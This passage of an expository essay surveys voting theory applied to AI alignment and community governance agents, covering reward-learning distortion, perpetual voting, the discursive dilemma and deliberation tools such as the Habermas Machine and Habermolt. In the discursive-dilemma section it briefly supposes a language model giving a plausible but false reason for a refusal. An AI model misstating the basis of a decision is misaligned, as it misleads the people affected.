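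Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions in ways that change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often replace the split in votes on each pair of options with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. Training then ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win (Copeland's rule). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related finding for data where only one person judges each pair. So two companies that collect the same opinions but prepare them differently could end up using different voting rules, perhaps without noticing.

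A reward model also has to score options that nobody has compared, so it works from their features, such as a plan's cost and warmth. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that such a model, if its complexity is limited, can rank x below y even when every voter prefers x. Roughly, the model fits the common comparisons and those between very different options, and gets a rare comparison between similar options wrong. Making the model somewhat more flexible doesn't rule this out. The proof uses constructed cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But any ordinary vote would respect a unanimous preference, and an operator can easily test whether a reward model does too.

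### How much benefit a rule can lose

A rule that has no information about how much people care will sometimes choose badly. *Distortion* measures this as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the rule delivers. With the association's ratings, the repair fund delivers 440 of a possible 600 points, a ratio of about 1.36. Plurality's choice, the fee cut, gives a ratio of 3.33.

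Those ratios hold for one set of ratings, and the worst case may be far worse. The owners could cast the same ballots even if only the 35 households that rank insulation first cared about the outcome. Those 35 would rate insulation at 10 and everything else close to 0, while the other 65 would rate every plan close to 0. Insulation would then total about 350 points. The repair fund would still win under Borda count and pairwise majority, but its total could be arbitrarily close to 0, so the ratio between the two totals has no upper limit.

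Researchers used to limit distortion by giving each voter one point of benefit to divide among the plans. This made plurality look surprisingly good. With three plans, a plurality winner has at least a third of the first choices, and each of those voters gives it at least a third of a point. It therefore gets at least a ninth of all the points, so the distortion can't exceed nine. A Borda winner, however, might get almost no points when there are four or more plans, because it could be everybody's second choice.

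Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, reached less pessimistic results by assuming that people choose partly at random. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and a person who gets u(x) from x and u(y) from y prefers x with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably choices follow benefits. If β is 5, someone who gains 0.2 more from x picks it 73% of the time, and someone who gains 1 more picks it 99% of the time. The data therefore reflect how strong preferences are, but only weakly, because a gain five times as large produces a lead less than five times as large.

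That makes some loss unavoidable. For example, a building of 100 households might have a long list of plans to choose from, one of which is a lift. One household would gain the full 1 from the lift and nothing from any other plan. The other 99 would gain nothing from the lift and about 0.004 each from every other plan. If β is 5, every comparison comes out 50–50, because the many faint preferences balance the one strong one. No method could identify the lift from these results except by luck, even though its total benefit is about 2.5 times that of any other plan.

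Gölz and colleagues proved bounds for standard training and for *Nash learning*, a method that doesn't give each option a single score. Its goal is to find a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so the association would get the repair fund. In the circular example, the lottery would pick insulation with probability 50%, the fee cut with 30% and the repair fund with 20%.

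| Method | Distortion, when β is large |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 |
| Standard training, free to choose any option | At least about β, and at most of order β² |
| Standard training, tied to a starting model | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exact bound for Nash learning is (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), and the proof takes only a few lines. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. For benefits u and v between 0 and 1,

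σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv)

The Nash lottery has average benefit N, and the best possible choice has average benefit B. The lottery beats the best choice at least half the time, so averaging both sides over people gives 0 ≤ β(N/4 − ℓB). Therefore B/N is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound.

In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) later lowered the upper limit for Borda count to twice the Nash bound. If β is 5, Nash learning can lose a factor of at most 2.5 and Borda count at most 5.1, however many options there are. Copeland's rule has the same limit as Borda count. Plurality does much worse when there are many options, and the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of options. This ranking reverses the older one, but it depends on whether people with weak preferences really do choose almost at random, and personal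 agents might not. An agent that always votes for whichever plan is slightly better for its member would raise β, and the votes would no longer reflect how strong preferences are.

The exponential result for standard training comes from a further restriction. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the one they started with, so that it doesn't start producing nonsense. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all the comparisons involve an option that the starting model almost never produces. The scores fit those comparisons well but rank the other two options in the wrong order. The restricted model can choose only between those two, so it picks the one with far less benefit.

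In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied that this mismatch is the real cause of the problem. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analysed a version of standard training that caps extreme scores. In a typical setting, its distortion is roughly β times B, where B limits how far the options in the comparisons differ from those the starting model produces. If no option is more than 20 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's output, or the reverse, B is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. According to the paper's lay summary, RLHF does not usually break down simply because users disagree.

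The reply removes only the most alarming result. Some loss is still unavoidable, and Nash learning still has the better worst-case guarantee. The practical lesson for somebody training a community agent is to ask members about the kinds of plan the agent will be able to propose.

A method with low average distortion can still serve a particular group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the Nash bound to every group on a predefined list, even where the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been 1.08 times as good as what it got, compared with 1.28 times under ordinary Nash learning. But the method works by giving different people different things, which suits coffee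 or the wording of an agent's messages better than a decision about whether the association should insulate a building.

All these bounds apply to methods that use only comparisons. A governance agent can also ask people how much they care, and Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, even getting two comparisons from the same person instead of one can reveal far more. Ratings bring back the temptation to exaggerate and the problem of finding a common scale, but ignoring strength of preference altogether leads to distortion.

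### Near-duplicate options

Under several of these rules, adding an option that is almost the same as an existing one can change the result. Suppose the owners' original rankings stay the same, but someone adds a fourth plan, identical to the fee cut except for a pointless £1 charge. Every household ranks it just below the fee cut. With four plans, Borda count awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so the fee cut gains a point from every household for ranking above the new plan. It now wins with 190 points, against 175 for the repair fund.

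Under plurality voting, duplicates usually hurt the plan they resemble. If the owners couldn't tell two fee cuts apart and split 23 to 22 between them, insulation would win with 35 votes.

Duplicate options can change the winner under Borda count even if people choose between them at random. In the circular example, the fee cut has the highest average win rate, 57.5%, and the repair fund has the lowest, 45%. If we add two more insulation plans that differ from the first only in the colour of the outside walls, the repair fund wins, though nobody's opinion of any plan has changed. The repair fund beats all three insulation plans and the fee cut loses to all three, so the repair fund's average rises to 55% and the fee cut's falls to 49%.

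This problem matters in practice because a language model asked for twenty draft plans may well produce twelve versions of the same idea. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward training is sensitive to near-duplicates. They propose giving each option less weight the more closely others resemble it. In a small test where language models judged answers to a single question, adding near-copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones. Adding exact copies does not change the result of Nash learning, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding even an extremely close imitation can.

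Somebody has to choose how the weighting measures the similarity between two options. A plan to pay for insulation in cash and a plan to pay for it with a fifteen-year loan might share nearly every word, so a measure based on text would treat them as copies. But an owner who is short of money this year, or who hates debt, would see them as very different.

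## Fairness and consistency over many decisions

The rules compared so far settle one question at a time. An agent may settle hundreds, and a rule that looks fair on each of them can still shut some members out for years or commit the community to contradictory views.

### The lasting minority

Suppose the association can pay for one improvement a year. The 60 households facing the street always want work done at the front, and the 40 facing the courtyard always want it done at the back. If the agent follows the majority every time, all ten improvements in ten years go to the front, and the votes of the 40 households never affect the outcome.

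*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) describes the same split among five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so it seems fair to eat Indian food 40% of the time, even though a majority prefers French food every week.

*Proportionality over time* makes this exact by requiring that if a share α of the voters agree with each other on all T decisions, they get their way on at least αT of them, rounded down. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) extends this to groups that agree only some of the time. If the group agrees on a share β of the decisions, it should get its way on at least αβT decisions, again rounded down. The courtyard households should therefore get their way on at least four decisions out of ten, or two if they agree with each other on only five.

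The promise has to be made to groups, because no rule can guarantee it for every individual. Lackner proves this using a series of yes-or-no decisions and one voter for every possible pattern of answers, which means 1,024 voters for ten decisions. Whatever the agent decides, one voter loses all ten times, even though half the voters agree with her each time.

### How a perpetual voting rule works

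Lackner's *perpetual voting rules* take past results into account, usually by giving people who have lost more weight in later decisions. One of them, Perpetual Consensus, would work like this in the association:

1. Every household starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the most weight wins.
2. The winners pay 100 points between them, one for each household in the association, in equal shares.
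3. Every household then receives 1 point, whether it won or lost.
4. A household whose weight has fallen to zero or below doesn't count, and doesn't pay, until its weight is positive again.

| Decision | Weight of each street household | Weight of each courtyard household | Front against back | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 to 40 | Front |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 20 to 80 | Back |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 80 to 20 | Front |
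| 4 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 40 to 60 | Back |
| 5 | 5/3 | 0 | 100 to 0 | Front |

After the fifth decision every weight is back to 1 and the pattern repeats, so over ten years the front gets six improvements and the back gets four.

Lackner and Maly (2021), in a second paper called *Perpetual Voting*, prove that no rule based only on losses is always proportional. This includes the seemingly simpler rule of adding a point for each loss and leaving the winners' points unchanged. If 50 households want the same thing and the other 50 each want something different, a lone household needs about 50 losses before it can outvote the group. The group therefore wins at least 98 of the first 100 decisions, when its proportional share is 50.

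Rules based only on wins have a different weakness. Perpetual PAV gives each voter a weight of 1/(wins + 1). After the front wins once, the back would win the next decision by 40 to 30. But if the agent first holds two votes that nobody opposes, such as one on mending the front door lock, everyone gains two wins and the front wins again, by 15 to about 13. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore keep the majority in charge by adding uncontested questions. Under Perpetual Consensus, a unanimous decision leaves the weights unchanged as long as they are all positive, because each household loses one point and gets one back.

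Perpetual Consensus is the only one of Lackner's eight rules that passes all three of his tests: proportionality in simple cases, no effect of unanimous decisions on other decisions, and a limit on how long anyone can go without a win. But the proven limit for n voters is (n² + 3n)/4 decisions, or 2,575 for 100 households. If the households vote once a year, that limit is too long to protect one with unusual tastes.

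Under Perpetual Consensus, a household that misses nine decisions gains a point each time, loses none, and returns with ten votes. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) tested filling in for absent voters with personal agents that learned from each voter's past approvals. In the simulations, 14 voters in a majority group and 6 in a minority group made 50 decisions. Absences led to longer losing streaks and less equal influence under most of the rules when no agents filled in. With agents, the results stayed fairly close to those at full turnout until voters were absent more than half the time.

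The test favored the agents because the simulated voters chose by weighing up the features of each option, which is exactly what the agents assumed when learning from them. With real members, an agent could wrongly approve the winning plan, leaving its member with a result she didn't want that still counts against her as a win.

### Decisions that are not turns to be taken

Sharing out decisions can reduce the total benefit to households even when it works. If every household gains equally from getting its way, letting the majority make all ten decisions satisfies 600 household wishes, while a six–four split satisfies 520. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies losses of this kind. Many people would accept this loss for the sake of the 40 households, but other objections are harder to answer.

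Some decisions should not be made by letting each group take a turn at winning. If 40 households think the fire doors are fine but a surveyor finds that they won't close, losing the last three votes doesn't entitle those households to win this one. They may have lost the earlier votes because they were wrong. Lackner concedes in a footnote that the case for including every minority doesn't necessarily hold in high-stakes politics, particularly where extremist opinions would harm society.

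Taking turns can also mean treating similar cases differently. Suppose two tenants ask to keep the same breed of dog. The agent lets the first keep hers because it was the pro-dog voters' turn to win, and refuses the second because those voters have just had their turn. The second tenant has a good complaint, however fairly the agent has treated the voters.

An experiment by Chandak and colleagues raises the same worry. They trained a separate model on each country's answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and had the models vote on new dilemmas. Where the countries disagreed, proportional voting rules spread satisfaction more evenly among them than a single model trained on everyone's answers. But making the decisions fairer to the countries is unfair to the people in the road if whom the car hits depends on which country's view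 lost the previous dilemma.

The rules also give every win equal weight. The courtyard households could win four votes about flower beds, lose the one about insulation, and still count as satisfied. Bachmann and colleagues say that a fair mechanism would ideally account for how strongly each decision affects people. Doing so would again give people a reason to exaggerate.

Even without ratings, members can pretend to have lost. In the first year, nine street households could claim to support the back, and the front would still win by 51 to 49. The 51 would be charged all 100 points and have 2 left between them, while the nine would keep 18. The street side as a whole would be no stronger than if everybody had been honest, so the nine gain only when they later want something their neighbours don't. If eleven households did the same, the front would lose. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*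 (2023) finds that such manipulation is possible under almost every rule for deciding several issues, but that under some rules it can leave the manipulator worse off. Personal agents could make this more common, as they could other kinds of strategic voting.

Perpetual voting therefore suits repeated choices about what people would like, such as the yearly improvement, where the options are all acceptable and matter about equally. It is unsuitable for decisions about safety, legal duties or individual people's requests.

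### One formula for every case

An agent could treat like cases alike by using a fixed scoring formula. Each member says how much weight to give features such as low cost or warmth. The agent combines these weights into one set and ranks every project by its total score.

Averaging households' weights, the obvious way to combine them, can shut out a minority completely. If 60 households give cheapness a weight of +1 and 40 give it −1, the average is +0.2. A formula with a weight of +0.2 ranks projects in the same order as one with +1, so the 60 households win every comparison.

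Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) prove in *The End Justifies the Mean* that a different kind of average, the *angular mean*, is proportional in the long run. It treats each member's weights as an arrow and picks the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to all of them. The two groups' arrows are 180° apart, so the angular mean lies 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. Weights whose arrows are an angle d apart give the same result in a share 1 − d/180° of comparisons, so the angular mean matches the majority in 60% of comparisons and the minority in 40%. The proof assumes that projects vary equally in every direction, so that no combination of features is more common than another.

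This result is clever, but the example shows that it can be odd. Turning 72° away from cheapness requires another feature. If that feature is the colour of the paint, which neither group cares about, the formula gives it about three times as much weight as cheapness. The minority then gets its 40% only because paint colour in effect randomises the decisions.

Baharav and colleagues also tested the methods on people's views about self-driving cars, kidney transplants and food donations. On the original data, people were similar enough that every method did about equally well. When the researchers kept only the two features on which people differed most, ordinary averaging gave the worst-served person less than a proportional share in two of the three datasets. The angular mean gave everyone at least a proportional share in all three.

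However, in a group of 404 people, as in the kidney data, one person's proportional share is to have the agent match their choices in about 0.25% of comparisons. The angular mean matched the worst-served person's choices in about 0.8% of comparisons, while a coin toss would match them in half. An agent can therefore pass the proportionality test and still decide against someone almost every time.

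### Anscombe's paradox

The losers don't even have to be a minority. Five households vote on three projects that matter equally to all of them:

| Household | Gym | Bicycle shed | Roof garden | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Yes (3 to 2) | Yes (3 to 2) | Yes (3 to 2) | |

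A majority supports each project, yet three of the five households are outvoted on two of the three projects. If the agent then asked all five to choose between building every project and building none, they would choose none by 3 to 2. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits this paradox to the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe.

A different majority can win each of three votes while the same two households belong to all three majorities. An operator who checked each of the agent's decisions against the votes would find nothing wrong. To notice that these households win every time, someone also has to count each member's wins and losses.

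The paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the votes. It requires more than half the voters to each lose on more than half the issues, so more than a quarter of all individual votes must lose. In the table, 6 of the 15 votes lose. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result that the paradox also can't occur when every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. Communities that mostly agree can therefore vote issue by issue with little risk of the paradox.

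As a compromise for the others, *The Price of Majority Support* suggests choosing the package closest to the issue-by-issue result among those that most voters can support. Here the agent could build the gym and the shed but not the roof garden. Four of the five households would get their way on two of the three projects, and household 3 would get nothing it wanted.

However, building all three beats this compromise by 3 to 2, building nothing beats building all three, and the compromise beats building nothing by 2 to 1, with two households indifferent. Each package loses to one of the others, so the agent can't settle the matter by holding more votes between them. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows that when voters differ about which issues matter most, the packages a majority will support can be very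 far from the issue-by-issue result.

### The discursive dilemma

Other problems arise when the answers to different questions have to fit together. Suppose the association's policy is to carry out work if it is needed and the association can afford it, and not otherwise. Ninety households give their views on replacing the lift:

| Households | Is it needed? | Is it affordable? | Should it go ahead? |
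|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Yes | No | No |
| 30 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority view | Yes (60 to 30) | Yes (60 to 30) | No (60 to 30) |

Each household has applied the policy correctly, but the majority views, taken together, violate it. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. A majority might find that there was a valid contract, and a majority might find that the defendant broke it, while most of the judges find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma* and prove that it doesn't depend on majority voting.

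They consider procedures that turn members' judgments on connected propositions into judgments for the group. The group's judgments should be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The procedure should meet three further conditions:

- It works for any combination of rational judgments that the members might hold.
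- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the group's view of each depends only on who accepts it, in the same way every time.

List and Pettit prove that no procedure can do all this when two or more people judge two propositions, along with the claims that both are true and that they are not both true. The result resembles Arrow's theorem, but it concerns judgments instead of rankings.

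In the lift case, for example, 60 households accept "needed", 60 accept "affordable" and 60 accept "not both". A procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the procedure rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that the lift is both needed and affordable, because it rejected "not both". That contradicts its rejection of "needed".

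To be sure of consistent decisions, a community has to give something up. It could require larger majorities, but with k propositions each majority must be larger than (k − 1)/k of the votes to guarantee consistency. For the three propositions here, that means more than two thirds, which none of them has, so the agent would have no view on any of them. With twenty propositions, the majority would have to be more than 95%. The community could also appoint somebody to decide when the votes conflict, or hope that discussion brings people's views closer together. The most practical choice is usually to let the votes on some propositions determine the rest.

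That leaves two main procedures. A *premise-driven* agent follows the votes on "needed" and "affordable" and replaces the lift, while a *conclusion-driven* agent follows the vote on the lift itself and does not replace it. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that the conclusion-driven procedure leaves the group with no view on the premises.

This is awkward for an agent that has to give reasons. If it refuses the lift, it can't truthfully tell a tenant in a wheelchair that the association thinks the lift is unnecessary or that it thinks the lift is too expensive, because a majority rejects each of those claims. A language model told to justify the refusal could easily give one of these reasons anyway, and it would sound sensible. The honest explanation is that only a third of the households think the lift is both needed and affordable, but this doesn't tell the tenant what would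 have to change for the answer to be yes.

Decisions can conflict even when they are made months apart. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to spend more on defence in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. An agent that has been in office for years will have a long record of such votes, and any new decision may conflict with some of them.

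### When written principles should give way

An agent that works from written principles that the members have approved is premise-driven. This makes it easier to predict and check, gives the two dog owners the same answer, and saves members from voting on every case. But members can approve a principle and still disagree with how the agent applies it. Even if all 90 households approved "do what is needed and affordable", the agent would still have to ask them, or decide for itself, whether the lift qualifies.

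The wording of the principles can also settle the outcome. If the policy contained only the question "Is this work worth doing now?", the lift would lose by 60 to 30, but splitting the question in two gets it built. List and Pettit point out that people disagree about what should count as a premise, and a household that is sure the lift is a bad idea may reasonably conclude that it isn't needed. Anscombe's paradox can also affect the whole document, so that members who approve the principles one at a time may mostly dislike most of the result. They should therefore vote on the complete text as well.

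A premise-driven agent can even do something that everybody opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by 2 to 1, and the agent would take their money even though all three reject the sacrifice.

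The agent can at least detect these conflicts by asking for both kinds of vote on important cases. Its next step should depend on who the decision is for. If the community is choosing what to buy for itself, and nobody outside the vote has a claim, the votes on the case should usually win, so the workers should keep their pay rise. This is especially true when the votes are lopsided or the decision is hard to undo.

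Principles should hold when the decision concerns a particular person's claim, when a law or charter binds the group, or when people have relied on the rule. If the association has promised step-free access to every floor, a majority shouldn't be able to withdraw it from one unpopular tenant. The lift is a hard case because it is a purchase, but for the tenant in the wheelchair it is also close to a claim.

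When members overrule a principle, the agent should ask them to amend it instead of recording an exception. If they rejected the lift because they distrust the contractor, a new rule about contractors would also apply to the next project. If nobody will support a general rule that explains the exception, the members may be treating somebody unfairly.

### Trading votes across issues

Members can sometimes do better by trading votes. In Angell and Huseby's example, each of three voters cares far more about one proposal than about the other two, so they would all gain by agreeing to pass all three proposals.

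But in Anscombe's table, households 1, 2 and 3 could agree to vote against everything. Each would then win two votes instead of one, while households 4 and 5 would go from three wins each to none, and total wins would fall from nine to six. A deal that helps everyone in it can easily harm the people left out, and the renters are always left out because they have no votes to offer. The association could require personal agents to publish any trade and let the other households object before the agents carry it out.

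A system called *storable votes* also lets members save votes from decisions they care little about and use them on later ones. Lackner objects that minorities have to plan carefully to get their fair share under this system, but a personal agent could do much of the planning. He also suggests adding compromise to perpetual voting, so that people who give way on something others consider critical get priority later. The courtyard households could then give up a year's flower beds for an urgent repair at the front without finding a trading partner.

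Trading votes is much more dangerous when the votes are about facts. If a household's agent votes that the lift is needed in return for support for the bicycle shed, the association's record will contain a judgment that the household doesn't hold, and a premise-driven agent will spend money based on it. Personal agents should be free to bargain over what their members want, but not over what their members believe.

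## One agent for the whole community or one for each member

Suppose all 100 owner households in the association have told an AI system what they want, and those who want to cut fees disagree with everyone else. A community agent would settle the dispute inside one model. Personal agents would leave it to a count that anyone can repeat, and a mediator would leave it to the owners.

### The Habermas Machine

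Researchers have tested mediators on far more people than the other designs. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried out a mediator called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Then:

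1. A language model writes many candidate group statements.
2. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the statements that did best.
4. The participants rank these themselves and write private critiques of the winner.
5. The machine uses the critiques to write new statements, and the group votes again.

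The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities among three options form a circle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority. In the earlier circular example, that is insulation's 60 to 40 win over the fee cut, so the fee cut wins. The method also prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting its vote.

In 75 groups of six, the researchers picked one member at random to write statements in competition with the machine. That member received some training and a cash bonus for each winning statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. Nobody in this experiment revised a draft.

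In other groups, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one about two times in three. To check whether they simply liked whatever came after they had done some work, the researchers had the machine write some of the later drafts without the critiques. Participants ranked those drafts lower.

People's own views also moved closer together. In one set of experiments, 23% of the groups were unanimous before the discussions and 39% were afterwards. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. But views converged to a similar degree in the rounds that a human mediator won, so having a common text to react to may matter more than having an AI write it.

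Minorities made up 29% of the members on average and had an estimated 29% of the influence on the wording of the first statement. Their estimated share of influence rose to 36% after the critiques. This is reassuring for a minority that fears a machine would ignore it, but the majority gained supporters more often than the minority did.

All this happened in tiny groups with nothing at stake. The machine's developers don't intend it to make binding decisions. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes the machine's statements as proposals for people to approve or reject, and suggests neighbourhood associations as one of the more practical places to use it.

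They also suggest working in layers for much larger groups. A model can now read thousands of opinions at once, but a statement that thousands of people will endorse may be short and bland, and it is hard to check that the model hasn't invented some of the opinions behind it. With layers, a thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statement at every level and see where their own view dropped out.

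Layers can distort the result, though. If each level followed its majority, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine doesn't simply follow majorities, so it should do better, but somebody needs to test how much of a minority's view survives three rounds.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role in deliberation. The participants never talk to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the 2024 experiments, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. The developers accept that private mediation builds less trust and empathy than meeting in person, though it also frees people from worrying about how they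 look to others. Neighbours who will live in the same building for years may benefit more from meeting in person than from a better draft.

### Virtual democracy

The Habermas Machine chooses which drafts to show by holding an election in which models vote in place of people. Using such elections to make actual decisions is called virtual democracy. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, worked on the idea with the food charity from the WeBuildAI experiment, where models of the stakeholders vote on who should get each donation. Trained on each person's answers to roughly 100 questions, the models correctly predicted about 90% of individual comparisons.

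Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They assumed that errors follow a standard pattern. If σ* is a person's true ranking and d(σ, σ*) is the number of pairs of options that the prediction σ puts in the wrong order, then

probability of predicting σ = φ^d(σ, σ*) / Z

Here φ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for less accurate models, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two options next to each other in the true ranking swap places with probability φ/(1 + φ), while options far apart hardly ever do.

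This can reverse a majority even if every model is equally accurate. Suppose the association is choosing among ten plans. Fifty-five households rank plan A first and plan B second, and the other 45 rank B first and A last. A beats B by 55 to 45. If φ is 0.25, each model has a 20% chance of swapping two neighbouring options, so about 11 of the 55 models will rank B above A. Almost none of the other 45 models will rank A above B, because those households place the two plans so far apart. B therefore wins by about 56 to 44. Adding more households in the same proportions makes this wrong result more certain.

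Kahng and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen under any rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form no cycle, including Copeland's rule and the Schulze method. Borda count is safer. If two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows, because Borda count averages positions and errors rarely move an option far. When φ is 0.25, an option rises by four or more places less than 1% of the time.

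But Borda count is robust only in the sense that prediction errors seldom change its result. In the ten-plan example, B gets 845 points from the true rankings and A gets 495, so Borda count chooses B even with perfect predictions. A community that wants the majority's favourite would do better to keep its voting rule and ask people directly about close comparisons, here by asking the 55 households whether they prefer A to B.

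The charity adopted Borda count partly because it is easy to explain. Staff can click on a recommended recipient and see its average position among donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, as well as features that make it stand out, such as a short drive.

A community has to weigh this advantage against the problem of duplicates. The Habermas Machine applies the Schulze method to predicted rankings, so prediction errors can affect its shortlist. Those errors would affect Borda count less, but it would be vulnerable to near-copies of a draft, as the second fee-cut plan with the £1 charge showed. Because the participants themselves vote on the drafts, a bad shortlist does less damage than a bad final decision would.

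Virtual democracy can also turn into a community agent. Kahng and colleagues describe an earlier project on self-driving cars with 1.3 million voters. A car in an emergency has no time to consult a model of each voter, so the designers merged the models into a single model of society's preferences, which may have made the result much less accurate. Nearly all reasonable voting rules agree on what the merged model should do, but the disagreements have moved into the merging step, where they are harder to see.

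### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website on which personal agents discuss questions and vote while their users are away. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, report on its first 140 discussions, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. An agent takes part as follows:

1. It interviews its user in a casual chat and saves what it learns in a *memory*, a text document that it carries from one discussion to the next.
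2. On a schedule that the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews the user on that topic.
3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions forbid hedging and tell it to admit when the memory gives no clear position.
4. It reads the other agents' opinions and may write a statement that it hopes everyone can accept.
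5. It ranks all the candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner.

Users can change the memory, the opinion, the ranking or the statement at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. If a new statement arrives after an agent has voted, the site places it in the middle of that agent's ranking until the agent next checks in, so some positions on a ballot may be placeholders that nobody chose.

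Agents that worked from memory alone tended to give similar opinions. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion on a scale where 1 means practically the same. The average was 0.745 for agents working from memory alone and 0.649 for agents that had just interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own software, probably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the use of a single model doesn't seem to explain the similarity. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

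The agents may fill gaps in what they know about their users with whatever language models usually produce on the subject. This is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from agents acting alone, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. A fairer test would be to interview a random half of the users and compare the two groups in the same discussions.

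#### Statements people recognise and statements they can use

Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using the same opinions from ten discussions. They wanted statements that were *representative* (agents would recognise them as their own) and *actionable* (somebody could draft a policy from them). "The building should be comfortable for everyone" would score badly for actionability, while "The managing agent will insulate the north wall by October, at no more than £3,000 per household" would score well, but the residents who want lower fees wouldn't recognise it as theirs.

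Two language models judged how representative each statement was. From every agent's point of view, each judge compared the statement with one that a single model had written after reading all the opinions.

| Method | How often agents preferred it to the single model's ordinary statement (judges: GPT, Claude) | How actionable it was, from 1 to 5 (judges: GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt: agents write and rank the statements | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
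| A single model, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| A single model, ordinary instructions | 50%, 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that no method does best on both measures, and that agents don't recognise the specific statements as theirs. The GPT judge's ratings strongly support this. The Claude judge, though, rated the specific statement nearly as representative as Habermolt's and much easier to act on, which would make it the better choice for most purposes. The size of the trade-off is still unclear, because there were only ten discussions, the two judges disagree this much, and the users themselves gave no ratings.

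The methods that separated writing statements from voting on them did worse on representativeness. This counts against the suspicion that agents voting on their own statements will write whatever would win, at the expense of their users' views. The Cooperative AI Foundation, where one of the researchers works, still compares Habermolt's process to a popularity contest that rewards bland statements.

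#### Few users correct their agents

Habermolt relies on users to notice when an agent gets them wrong, but of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Low and colleagues tried a weekly email that showed users the agent action most likely to misrepresent them, but revisions remained rare.

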